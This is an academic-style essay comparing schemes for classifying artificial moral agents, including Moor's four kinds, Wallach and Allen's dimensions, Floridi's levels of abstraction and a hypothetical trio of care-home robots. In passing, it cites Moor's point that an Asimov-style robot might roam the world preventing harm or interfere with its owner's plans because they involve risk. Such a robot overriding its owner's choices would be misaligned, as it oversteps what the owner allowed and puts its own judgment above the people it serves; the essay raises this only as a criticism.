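# Classifying artificial moral agents by what can be observed and by the processes behind their behaviour

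## What is an artificial moral agent, and on what basis could machines be sorted?

An artificial moral agent is a machine that is a moral agent in some sense, but philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for about 25 years over which sense that should be. Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) credits Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser with first proposing, in 2000, that some machines capable of autonomous behaviour and intelligent information processing qualify as moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes two uses of the term. In the demanding use, an artificial moral agent has rights and responsibilities. In the weaker use, "agent" means roughly what it does in software engineering, and questions of rights and responsibility do not come up.

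Several writers have sorted machines into kinds or degrees of moral agent, as James Moor did in 2006 with his four kinds of ethical agent. Machines could be sorted by what they do or by the processes behind their behaviour. Which basis is better depends partly on what moral agency is, so this section begins with the basic terms.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, contrasts people and dogs, which do things, with trees, which grow leaves without performing any act. Brey applies the same distinction to one person. John's drinking milk is an action because it is explained by his fear that he is dehydrating and his belief that milk will quench his thirst. When he blinks because sand has got into his eye, he is merely behaving, since the blink has only a physical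 cause.

Only some agents are moral agents. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, counts toddlers as agents but not as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Brey finds that on most definitions, a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to keep to moral standards, and it bears responsibility for what it does. Semler points out that some philosophers stress obligations, others competence in moral matters, and others openness to praise and blame, and that it seems possible to have at least some of these without the others. A broad definition covers most uses: a moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong and whom, on most accounts, they can hold responsible for them.

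A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes moral patients as recipients and moral agents as actors. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent. Whether something can be an agent without being a patient is less clear, since Kantian ethics, for example, treats every moral agent as a patient too. Semler takes no side on how the two relate, and one can ask whether a machine can do wrong without first deciding whether anyone can wrong it.

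### Harm, wrongdoing and blame

Semler uses the case of Tommy, who destroys Marvin's house, to show that the moral questions we can ask about Tommy depend on what he is. If Tommy is a strong gust of wind, he is the source of the damage, but there are no further moral questions about him. If he is a giraffe, he may have acted, but hardly anyone would say that he acted wrongly. If he is an adult human, he may well have done something wrong, and whether he deserves blame is a further question. For example, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has arguably done the wrong thing, but most people would not blame her.

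Being a source of harm, being a moral agent and being blameworthy are different things. Semler uses the distinction between moral agency and blameworthiness to classify moral agents as "deontic" if their actions can be morally wrong, and "responsible" if we can also ascribe responsibility to them.

Writers disagree about what counts as a moral agent. According to Brey, Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson called a speed bump a moral agent because, unlike a pothole, it was designed to slow cars and thereby enforces a moral rule. Brey thinks that calling it an agent hides an important difference between people and artifacts. He prefers the term "moral factor" for any part of a network of people and things that has moral implications. Under this term, a speed bump can matter morally without doing right or wrong.

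Others separate wrongdoing from blame. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, quoted in Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), argue that a machine does not need intentions or free will to do the correct thing in a dilemma and justify it by citing an acceptable principle. It would need them only to bear responsibility. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders similarly hold that an artificial agent can be a source of evil even though nobody should blame it. Behdadi and Munthe point out a problem with this separation: if the machine is not to blame, and its makers could not have predicted what it would do, there may be a wrong for which no one is to blame. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap".

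Some definitions do not allow the separation. *When is any agent a moral agent?* defines moral agency as the context in which we can appropriately hold an agent responsible for its actions and their consequences. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* also ties moral agency to accountability, and adds that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can consciously experience states like pride and shame. On definitions like these, a machine that reliably did the right thing but felt nothing would not count as a moral agent.

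### The standard view and the functionalist view

Behdadi and Munthe find two rival conceptions of moral agency behind these disagreements. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that agent. The functionalist view requires only certain behaviours and reactions, which a supporter of the standard view would regard as mere indicators of the capacities that matter.

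Deborah Johnson's version of the standard view has four conditions:

1. The entity causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, consisting of its own beliefs, desires and other intentional states, that amounts to a reason for acting.
3. That internal state directly causes the event.
4. The event has some effect of moral importance.

Johnson holds that computers fail the second and third conditions. They lack the relevant mental states, so their behaviour has no moral quality of its own, however much it resembles human action from outside.

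Floridi and Sanders, the best-known functionalists in this debate, set three conditions, none of which mentions a mind. The entity must interact with its environment (interactivity). It must be able to change itself and its interactions independently of immediate external influence (independence, which they called autonomy). The outcome of its interactions must also be able to alter how it makes such changes (adaptability). These conditions are weaker than Johnson's in some respects but not in all. Behdadi and Munthe note that adaptability requires a responsiveness to the environment that Johnson's conditions leave out.

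Those who think moral agency requires consciousness have mainly given two reasons. They argue that competent moral judgment depends on feelings such as compassion and on a conscious grasp of moral values, and that praise and blame are pointless if the recipient cannot feel remorse or pride. Functionalists reply that nobody has direct access to another person's mental states. People rely on observable features when they treat one another as moral agents, so functionalists conclude that those features are what moral agency involves.

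That conclusion goes further than the premise. Johansson accepts that we can only go by observable features but draws a weaker conclusion. On this view, moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but in practice we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of these states as if it had them. Behdadi and Munthe think this "as if" position removes much of the practical case for redefining moral agency. They seem to be right, since we can keep a demanding concept and still use behaviour as evidence that something meets it.

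They argue more broadly that the participants often use different concepts of moral agency, frequently without explaining them, and so disagree much less than they suppose. For example, the Andersons' claim that a machine can do the right thing and justify it is compatible with Johnson's claim that a machine has no mental states of its own to make its behaviour an action.

Recent papers differ in much the same way. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that can make moral decisions without human intervention or can reason morally, though it accepts that they do not meet every condition for being a traditional moral agent, such as having a sense of self. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside whether language models really are moral agents and considers only whether they behave in ways that reliably approximate a human moral agent. *A Moral Agency Framework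 for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that we may not assume AI systems to be moral agents, partly because a designer can make a system respond to incentives and can just as easily make it stop. Someone could consistently accept both of the last two positions.

Behdadi and Munthe partly acknowledge the limits of the diagnosis. They say in a note that Johnson's consciousness requirement really is incompatible with Floridi and Sanders's proposal, and that the two sides also hold incompatible positions on whether a designed machine could ever be independent enough. They would rather ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency. But anyone who classifies machines as moral agents still has to say what a moral agent is.

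### Two bases for sorting, and three meanings of "process"

An observable-feature scheme classifies machines by criteria that someone can check from outside, at a stated level of access, without settling what the machine thinks or feels. The criteria might be the machine's effects, responsiveness, independence or capacity to learn. On a process-based account, moral agency depends on how the machine's behaviour comes about. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) leans towards process because it treats moral agency as a matter of entities' internal motivations, and legal agency as a matter of the external conditions under which they interact.

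The word "process" is ambiguous, as a thought experiment in Semler helps to show. An extraterrestrial, TJ, arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people. Suppose that all of TJ's behaviour is consistent with being a moral agent. Would it matter if scientists then found that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, or of tiny people in a control room? Would it matter if TJ had come from a laboratory or a magician's spell rather than from biological parents?

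The question about the brain is partly about computation, meaning the steps that lead from input to output, and partly about mental states and reasons. These need separate treatment because two people could agree on every computational step inside a machine and still disagree about whether any of it amounts to a belief, or to acting for a moral reason. Johnson's conditions concern mental states in this sense. The question about TJ's origin concerns history, which is distinct from both. Two machines could run identical software, one after long training and the other because an engineer copied the files across in a minute.

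### Three robots

In a hypothetical care home, three robots remind patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses a dose, the robot has to decide whether to alert a nurse.

The example is simplified but plausible. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient to take a medication. Slides on their work, available from Internet2 (2017), list the robot's perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning", next to duties such as minimising harm to the patient and maximising respect for autonomy. The possible actions include reminding, warning and notifying.

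In the invented case, ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, including whether missing the dose could do serious harm, whether the patient seems confused, whether the patient has given a reason, and whether the patient has refused before. This allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different situations. The robots have faced 1,000 of these, and their verdicts matched each time. Nobody has compared them in the other 24.

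Take a confused patient who refuses a heart drug that it would be dangerous to miss. All three robots alert the nurse, and they get there in different ways:

- The first robot has a table of stored answers. It finds the row that matches the ten features and reads off "alert".
- The second has a short list of duties that its makers wrote down: prevent harm, benefit the patient, respect the patient's choices. It scores how far an alert would serve or violate each duty in this situation, multiplies each score by the weight of that duty, and adds up the results. The total favours an alert.
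- The third is a neural network, a program that passes the ten features through layers of arithmetic. Its makers trained it on verdicts from human carers, adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs matched theirs. They did not write any duty into it.

How much of this is observable depends on who is looking. A patient's daughter sees only whether a nurse comes. The ward manager can read the log of 1,000 verdicts. The developer can open the files and find a table in one robot, a list of weighted duties in another and many numbers in the third. The developer can therefore observe whether a robot contains a stated duty to respect the patient's choices, while for the daughter that duty is part of a hidden process.

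Access to a machine's processes is also limited in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that automated decisions are often opaque to the people they affect, and that decisions made with machine learning are typically opaque to experts too, who may not know what pattern the system has found. The developer can print every number in the third robot and still be unable to explain why it alerted the nurse. The files may not record how those numbers were produced, and even a full record of the computation would not settle the argument about mental states.

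For the same reason, an outsider may not be able to check whether a machine meets a functionalist criterion. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines an AI system's moral capacities by functional roles, such as forming rules and checking them for consistency, and makes no claim about conscious experience. But a log of verdicts may not show whether a robot checks anything for consistency. The first robot's verdicts could be perfectly consistent because someone else checked them before filling in the table.

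The three robots belong together if we sort them by their verdicts so far, but each is different if we sort them by computation. Johnson would also group them together, but because she would say that none of them acts at all. Someone who cares about history might separate the trained network from the two robots whose answers or duties came directly from their makers. Are the three robots one kind of moral agent or three?

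## How do the best-known schemes rank machines as ethical agents?

James Moor's widely cited scheme would put at least two of the three care-home robots in different classes, although all three have given the same verdicts. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and restated them in 2007 and 2009. Another well-known scheme, from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009), would sort the same robots differently.

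### Moor's four kinds

The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the examples of a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time and a robotic camel jockey that reduced the need to exploit children as riders in Qatar. To place a machine in this category, an assessor has to examine its effects, some of which may occur far from the machine. An assessor who studied only the robotic camel jockey would miss its benefit to the children who no longer had to ride.

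Moor's imaginary "Goodman agent" shows that a machine's classification at this level can change with its effects, even if its code stays the same. The program compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year, so it treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the late twentieth century. Moor counts it as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose makers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. For example, cockpit devices warn pilots when the plane is near the ground or on a collision course. Cash machines have to pay out the right amount, and they also check the available funds and often limit daily withdrawals. Moor describes this as a kind of built-in virtue, and he allows for built-in vice too. A computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an implicit unethical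 agent.

Here the assessor has to look at the design. A thousand correct payouts are good evidence that a cash machine is reliable, but they do not show whether it has a safeguard against overpayment or has not yet been in a situation where it would fail.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which have three laws imprinted on their brains and consult them before acting. The robots may not harm humans or allow them to come to harm, must obey humans unless this would break the first law, and must protect themselves unless this would break either of the others. For Moor, a machine like this acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. An assessor therefore has to examine its internal processing, since a robot without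 any such laws might also never harm anyone.

A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The prime example is a normal adult human. Assessors have no agreed way to check a machine for any of these features.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan divide explicit agents into those that handle moral problems in one domain, such as warfare or medicine, and those that can handle almost any moral problem. They regard a fully general explicit agent as the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent. If they are right, an assessor could never tell the two apart by watching what they do.

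Moor's scheme uses a different criterion at each level, so its four kinds of agent are not degrees of one property. Moor accepts that a machine can belong to more than one kind. A machine of a higher kind does not necessarily behave better, and many people would prefer a cash machine to a robot that followed Asimov's first law. Moor points out that the law might oblige a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk.

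The scheme's criteria are also only partly observable. In the care home, only the developer could examine a robot's design and processing, and even the developer could not directly check for consciousness or free will.

### A definition about processing and a test of outputs

Moor wants explicit agents to be evaluated empirically. He suggests comparing a robot's decisions with human decisions, or asking the robot to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. He thinks the second method would be more credible, because humans often disagree about ethics. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would consider its competence in that area established by induction.

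Moor defines explicit agents by how they process ethical information, but both of his tests concern what they produce. A justification is also an output, though it may look like a report on the processing. If the first care robot's table included a well-written reason for each of the 1,024 verdicts, the robot could pass Moor's preferred test by looking up the right row.

Moor defends his approach with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a computer's behaviour from its physical makeup (the physical stance), from the functional specifications of its hardware and programming (the design stance), or by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals (the intentional stance). Moor argues that physical and design explanations of complex systems are too cumbersome for many practical purposes. He holds that the three stances are consistent because they describe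 the same system at different levels of abstraction. Using the intentional stance, we could predict what an explicit ethical robot will do from its belief in certain principles, its understanding of the facts and its desire to act rightly. He accepts that the design and physical levels can supply important evidence, but thinks that the overall examination works best at the intentional level.

This defence of the intentional stance is reasonable if the aim is to predict robots, but less convincing if the aim is to identify explicit agents. Moor says that people often take the stance towards a word processor, which corrects a misspelling because it "believes" that the writer should use a different spelling. The stance would presumably also work for a cash machine, which we could describe as wanting to protect the account holder's money. But the cash machine is an implicit agent, so the stance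 fits both implicit and explicit agents and cannot distinguish between them.

One way to remove the tension is to weaken the definition. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. He adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Neither remark appears in the 2009 version. Keeping the "as if" clause makes the definition fit the tests, but it greatly weakens the claim that explicit agents act from ethics. Without the clause, the tests measure how competent a machine is but don't establish which kind of agent it is.

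The second reading seems to me a better account of what the tests can establish, since Moor himself presents their result as competence in an area of decision-making. Others have tried to draw the distinction formally, for instance by asking whether the machine can violate the norm.

Moor's four kinds rank machines as ethical agents, but which decisions we should hand over to them is a separate question. Even proven competence would not settle it. In Moor's example, a robot is competent to choose someone's next meal, but she would justifiably prefer to choose for herself. But he also thinks a robot might distribute aid more fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005.

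### Where Winfield placed his own robot

A robot's builder has the access needed to apply Moor's definition. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, considered where his own laboratory robot belonged in Moor's scheme.

Before acting, the robot simulates each of its possible next actions in what Winfield calls a "consequence engine". It then evaluates the consequences and applies safety and ethical rules to choose an action. Winfield argues that this amounts to reasoning about ethics, which makes the robot an explicit ethical agent. He regards a robot that simply stops when it detects a person in front of it as an implicit one.

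He says his robot is not a full ethical agent, because it has to follow the harm-minimisation rules that its makers coded into it and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He calls it an "ethical zombie". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read his team's paper, thought the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it can choose the right action all things considered.

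Winfield's grounds for classifying the robot all concern its processing. The robot cannot give justifications, so it would fail the test that Moor prefers, while the care robot with a column of stored reasons might pass. If it did, the definition and the test would classify each machine in opposite ways.

People who agree on how Winfield's robot works could still disagree about which kind of ethical agent it is. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, regards most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit agents because their moral behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints and not from deliberation about values. Winfield's robot also has hard-coded rules, but it uses simulation to work out how they apply. Whether this is enough for ethical reasoning depends partly on what ethical reasoning is, which cannot be settled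 by examining the source code.

Formosa and Ryan's imaginary car raises a similar problem. In an unavoidable crash, the car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because this will maximise total happiness and maximising happiness is right. They classify it as an explicit agent limited to one domain, and think a very simple version could probably be built already. But suppose another manufacturer writes the same counting rule to reduce insurance claims. If the code in both cars only counts pedestrians, the cars differ in why someone wrote it. An assessor who wanted to call one car ethical and the other merely safe would need to know why the code was written as well as how it works.

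### Wallach and Allen's two dimensions

Wallach and Allen place technologies along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values. An article in Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help, describes autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as the inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace, though temperature has little to do with ethics.

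A machine's autonomy and its ethical sensitivity can differ widely, which Moor's single scale does not show. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, the Andersons' advice program on medical ethics, is sensitive to ethical considerations but does almost nothing by itself.

The scheme Wallach describes also has three levels. With *operational morality*, the moral significance of what a machine does lies entirely with its designers and users. Wallach explained in a talk for the Carnegie Council that designers more or less know where these systems will operate, so they can often foresee the challenges and program the responses. This becomes harder when a system enters more open settings, or becomes so sophisticated that even its designers cannot predict what it will do. *Functional morality* is the capacity to make moral judgments in such conditions without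 direct human instructions. The third level is *full moral agency*, which Wallach groups with human-level intelligence and tries to play down as speculative.

An assessor can learn quite a lot about the two dimensions from outside. A ward manager could examine a care robot's autonomy by listing what it may do without approval. She could examine its sensitivity by changing one feature of a case at a time, such as whether the patient seems confused, and checking whether the robot's verdict changes. She would need permission to experiment, but not access to the robot's code.

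The boundary between operational and functional morality is harder to observe if it depends on what the designers can foresee, since this is partly a fact about the designers. If two teams installed the same software but only one had worked through every situation in advance, only that team could predict what the software would do. If the boundary depends instead on the machine's capacity for moral judgment, we again have to ask what happens inside the machine.

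In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) applies the three levels to types of AI system. Tools such as search engines have operational morality, because their design incorporates their engineers' values. Assistants have functional morality. They act independently in open environments and use hard-wired ethical rules to respond to ethically relevant features. Dignum reserves full ethical behaviour for "artificial moral agents", which can reflect on themselves, argue about their moral behaviour and adjust it to their partners and context.

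Dignum's account differs from Wallach's in ways that affect how machines are sorted. Wallach associates hard-programmed responses with operational morality, while Dignum allows hard-wired rules at the functional level. Distinguishing a fixed response from a fixed rule that applies to many situations might reconcile the two. The difference is bigger at the top level, where Yale Scientific describes robots with full moral agency as sentient, while Dignum mentions only abilities such as reflection and argument. Assessors using the same three labels could therefore be looking for quite different things.

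In 2020, Cervantes and colleagues reviewed two decades of models and proposed a more technical taxonomy, which sorts artificial moral agents by the strategies and criteria they use to deal with ethical problems. It adds detail to Moor's scheme, whose explicit kind could include both a program that applies written duties and a neural network that has learned from examples. Engineers usually call the first approach top-down and the second bottom-up, and many systems combine them. Zhong, Song and colleagues also categorise existing approaches from a more technical perspective in *Computational Machine Ethics*. These taxonomies are useful mainly to people who know how a system works, and they are less helpful for judging how much of a moral agent it is.

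### Sorting the care-home robots and a language model

The table gives plausible placements for the three care-home robots and a current language-model assistant. Such assistants learn from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, and many can also use other software on a user's behalf. All four machines have ethical consequences, so each is at least an ethical impact agent.

| Machine | Moor | Wallach and Allen |
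|---|---|---|
| Robot with stored answers | Implicit | Operational |
| Robot with weighted duties | Explicit, in a narrow domain | Operational or functional |
| Robot with a trained network | Implicit or explicit | Operational or functional |
| Language-model assistant | Implicit or explicit | Functional, or full on Dignum's description |

The robot with stored answers is the easiest to classify, because its makers decided every verdict in advance and it has no principles to interpret. But an assessor who saw only the log and a set of persuasive justifications might call it an explicit ethical agent.

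The robot with weighted duties represents ethical considerations and resolves conflicts between them, which is close to Moor's definition of an explicit agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) adds, in its summary of Moor, that an explicit agent's normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning process. The robot meets this criterion too. A sceptic might reply that the robot has fixed weights and only ten features to consider, so it adjusts its principles to new situations in a very limited sense.

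A trained neural network is harder to classify. Moor says a machine might acquire ethical insight by training a neural network, so he does not require anyone to have written the principles down. Formosa and Ryan count a network trained on ethical data as potentially an explicit ethical agent because it can adjust its behaviour to novel situations. In the care home, however, people have compared the robots' verdicts in all but 24 situations. An assessor following Tolmeijer and colleagues would look for normative premises in the network and might find only numbers.

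Wallach and Allen's dimensions group the three robots together. All three have the same power to alert a nurse and use the same ten inputs, so they have equal autonomy and sensitivity as Yale Scientific explains those terms. Its article uses a care robot whose patient refuses medication as an example of operational morality, because the designers can anticipate the situation. This applies to the trained network too, since its developer could run all 1,024 situations through it in advance and record the verdicts, without being able to explain any of them. But someone who followed Dignum would probably call the robot with weighted duties functional, because it uses hard-wired rules to respond to ethically relevant features.

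Assessors could disagree most about language-model assistants. Developers train these assistants to refuse some dangerous requests, which suggests that they are implicit agents. But if a user asks whether to alert a nurse, an assistant can typically name the competing considerations, recommend an action and justify it. This is evidence of competence by Moor's test, and many people would call the assistant explicit. Someone applying his definition strictly would ask whether those considerations helped produce the recommendation. Czyszczoń calls most current systems implicit because their constraints are hard-coded. This doesn't settle the question either, because that description fits a simple content filter well, but much of what a language model does comes from training.

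Summaries of Moor's scheme can change how a machine ranks. Robohub summarises full ethical agents, the top kind, as machines that can make explicit moral judgments and justify them. By that summary alone, a language-model assistant would seem to qualify, but Moor's own definition also requires consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The assistant's place in Wallach and Allen's scheme depends partly on how people use it. A model that only answers questions has little autonomy. The same model has much more if a hospital lets it call nurses and change medication schedules. In either role, it deals with situations its developers did not foresee, so functional morality seems the natural level. Since it can also argue about moral questions and revise its answers, someone using Dignum's description might place it higher.

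Even the schemes' own examples are not always classified the same way. Moor uses the robot camel jockey to illustrate ethical impact agents, but Wallach recalls it as Moor's classic example of an implicit agent.

Some evidence suggests that people can disagree about how to classify a machine even when it is well documented. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the type of ethical theory in each. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". The team then asked the machines' creators to check the classifications. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed and 12 proposed changes or additional citations, most of them minor.

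The assessors sorted machines by ethical theory rather than by Moor's kinds, and they agreed on most papers. But they had written descriptions of how the machines worked. People who have only a machine's outputs would probably find it harder to agree.

### Is anything below a full agent an agent at all?

Some philosophers would reject most of this sorting because they draw a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else. Moor anticipated this objection in 2006 and distinguished two forms. One is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all. The other is that no machine can become a full ethical agent, because no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He replied that machine ethics would be possible even if either were true.

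Two claims together imply that no machine can be an ethical agent of any kind: that only full ethical agents count as ethical agents, and that no machine can be a full ethical agent. Neither claim is enough alone, because a machine might still become a full agent if only the first is true, and machines could still be lesser ethical agents if only the second is. To resist the conclusion, Moor has to show that at least one of the claims is false.

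In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues, against Moor, that "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Wandmacher does not dispute Moor's rejection of the claim that no machine could be a full moral agent. On this view, there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents. A machine would not qualify just because it modelled moral behaviour or because people could use it in morally charged ways.

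Moor's later papers suggest a reply, at least for explicit agents. He compares ethics with chess. A chess program lacks consciousness and free will, but it can play because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well enough to make reasonable moves. He asks why ethics should be different. People may need free will to overcome temptation and self-interest, but designers might build robots without these weaknesses. He also suggests that we could hold such robots causally responsible and repair them when they malfunction.

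I find the objection persuasive for ethical impact agents. Like Brey's speed bump, a watch can have good effects without doing anything right or wrong. Formosa and Ryan likewise think "agent" makes little sense for a kettle that can burn someone's hand, and they reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit and full kinds. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defines a moral agent, and note that one can dispute whether even an autopilot is an agent. They prefer the term "ethical machines", which lets them classify the machines without settling the dispute.

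Explicit agents are a harder case. The chess comparison shows that some activities that seem to need intelligence do not need consciousness, but the dispute is over whether ethics is one of them. Chess has rules that define legal moves and winning, whereas people disagree about what makes an action right and whether the agent's motive matters. Moor could say that the robot with weighted duties acts from ethics in a limited way when it weighs a patient's safety against the patient's choice. Wandmacher could accept the same description of its code and say that the robot only models what a moral agent does.

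## How can moral agency be defined by observable features alone?

People can avoid disputes like the one between Moor and Wandmacher by stating which features of a machine they are considering before they classify it. Floridi and Sanders (2004) take this approach in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* and arrive at what they call "mind-less morality", in which a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi gives a fuller version in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

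### Observables and levels of abstraction

The method in Floridi and Sanders's (2004) *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* starts with a variable and the set of values it may take. For a traffic light in Rome, the variable might be colour and the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it would need a fourth value, because red and amber show together for part of the cycle. The variable becomes an *observable* once someone states which feature of the world it stands for. Two researchers who both record "height" have different observables if one measures in feet and the other in metres.

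A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone tasting wine might attend to its colour, sweetness and acidity, while someone ordering it might attend to the maker, vintage and price. Neither level is the correct one, but the taster's level does not include the price. The last step is to state which combinations of values can occur. For example, the four traffic lights at a junction cannot all be green at once if they are working properly.

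Leaving out an observable can make an orderly process look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess but seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column appears to stand still, and the viewer cannot tell whether a move will capture a piece. The game looks almost random, although the players are following the ordinary rules. A viewer who also sees which row each piece is in can recover the whole game.

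For Floridi and Sanders, an observable need not come from measurement or perception, and may be part of a purely conceptual model. A program's code can therefore be an observable if the person choosing the level of abstraction includes it. The method allows internal processes to be included, but Floridi and Sanders exclude them when they choose a particular level for discussing moral agency.

### Three criteria and eight combinations

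Floridi first defines an agent very loosely, as any system that produces an effect on its environment. This definition fits an earthquake as well as a person, so he adds three criteria from his work with Sanders: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An interactive system can change its state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change, through its interactions, the rules by which its state changes. Autonomy in this sense requires much less than it does in Wallach and Allen's scheme.

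An agent has to meet all three criteria at the chosen level. Floridi illustrates the possible combinations with things that someone watches through an ordinary video camera for 30 seconds. The viewer may use only what the camera shows and has to ignore anything she already knows about rocks or people.

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Floridi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
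| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox or mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut (a vehicle that crushes whatever is in its path) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice |

The classifications can change with the level of abstraction. The rock would count as interactive if the camera ran long enough to show it eroding. Floridi gives no example of something that is only adaptable, because he finds it hard to conceive of something that adapts without being interactive or autonomous.

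Some of the other examples are hard to accept. If adaptability means that a system's interactions change its rules, then a system that does not interact cannot be adaptable, and the solar system is in the wrong row. It is also unclear how 30 seconds of video could show that a thermostat, or even Alice, had changed the rules it follows. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat as interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. This is not strictly a contradiction, because he is using a different level of abstraction, but it suggests that the criteria are harder to apply than they look. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a chapter in a collection of critical essays on Floridi, also calls the examples "particularly problematic" and offers its own table of how the three criteria relate.

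### From agents to moral agents

Floridi defines a moral agent by adding one condition to his definition of an agent. The agent must be capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil.

Floridi imagines two carers, H and W, on a hospital's security cameras. The viewer can see that both are interactive, autonomous and adaptable, because they respond to a patient's condition, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is a human and the other is a program. He argues that if the viewer cannot tell which is which, she should accept that some programs are moral agents.

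A supporter of the standard view would reply that the viewer's difficulty only shows how much the cameras leave out. Floridi considers whether she could distinguish the two carers by their goals, intentions or freedom. Goals would not distinguish them, because programs can also behave in goal-directed ways. Intentions might, but he doubts that anyone has reliable access to them. He says that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently.

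The reply about freedom is hard to reconcile with his own method. As the chess example shows, a process can look non-deterministic merely because the viewer is missing some observables. Someone with more access to the program might find that it could have done only one thing in that situation.

### Accountability without responsibility

The objection Floridi takes most seriously is that nobody can sensibly praise or blame a program. He agrees that scolding an app would be ridiculous, but answers by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states.

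Oedipus was accountable but not responsible for killing his father and marrying his mother, because he did not know who they were. Floridi makes a similar point about search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives while playing what to them is a game. Parents also judge the behaviour of small children whom they do not yet hold responsible.

Floridi has a practical reason for making this distinction. Large teams write software, often using components from elsewhere, and managers, testers and maintainers all affect the result. Programs may also learn, or interact in ways that nobody could foresee. Floridi thinks that in some cases no individual human is accountable for what a program does, and that people should stop insisting on finding one. Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished moral evil, such as war, from natural evil, such as earthquakes. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders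 think that autonomous programs have produced a hybrid of the two.

People can also act when they find a program accountable for harm. Floridi suggests that they could monitor and modify the program, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without a backup. He points out that antivirus software already offers similar choices when it finds an infected file.

The distinction is useful, but he does not apply it consistently. He makes accountability a necessary condition of moral responsibility, but he also says that parents may be responsible for their adult children's behaviour without being accountable for it, and he suggests the same of engineers and the agents they design. One way to fix this would be to hold the engineers both accountable and responsible for the design, and the agent accountable for what it then does.

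Floridi compares re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, in order to show that correcting a program is not punishment. This comparison raises a harder problem. Nobody thinks the river is a moral agent, so if we should treat the program as we treat the river, calling it "accountable" seems to add little to saying that it caused the harm. Floridi could reply that the program, unlike the river, is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. He would then have to explain why meeting these three criteria makes the program a moral agent, and it isn't obvious that an ability to change one's own rules can do this.

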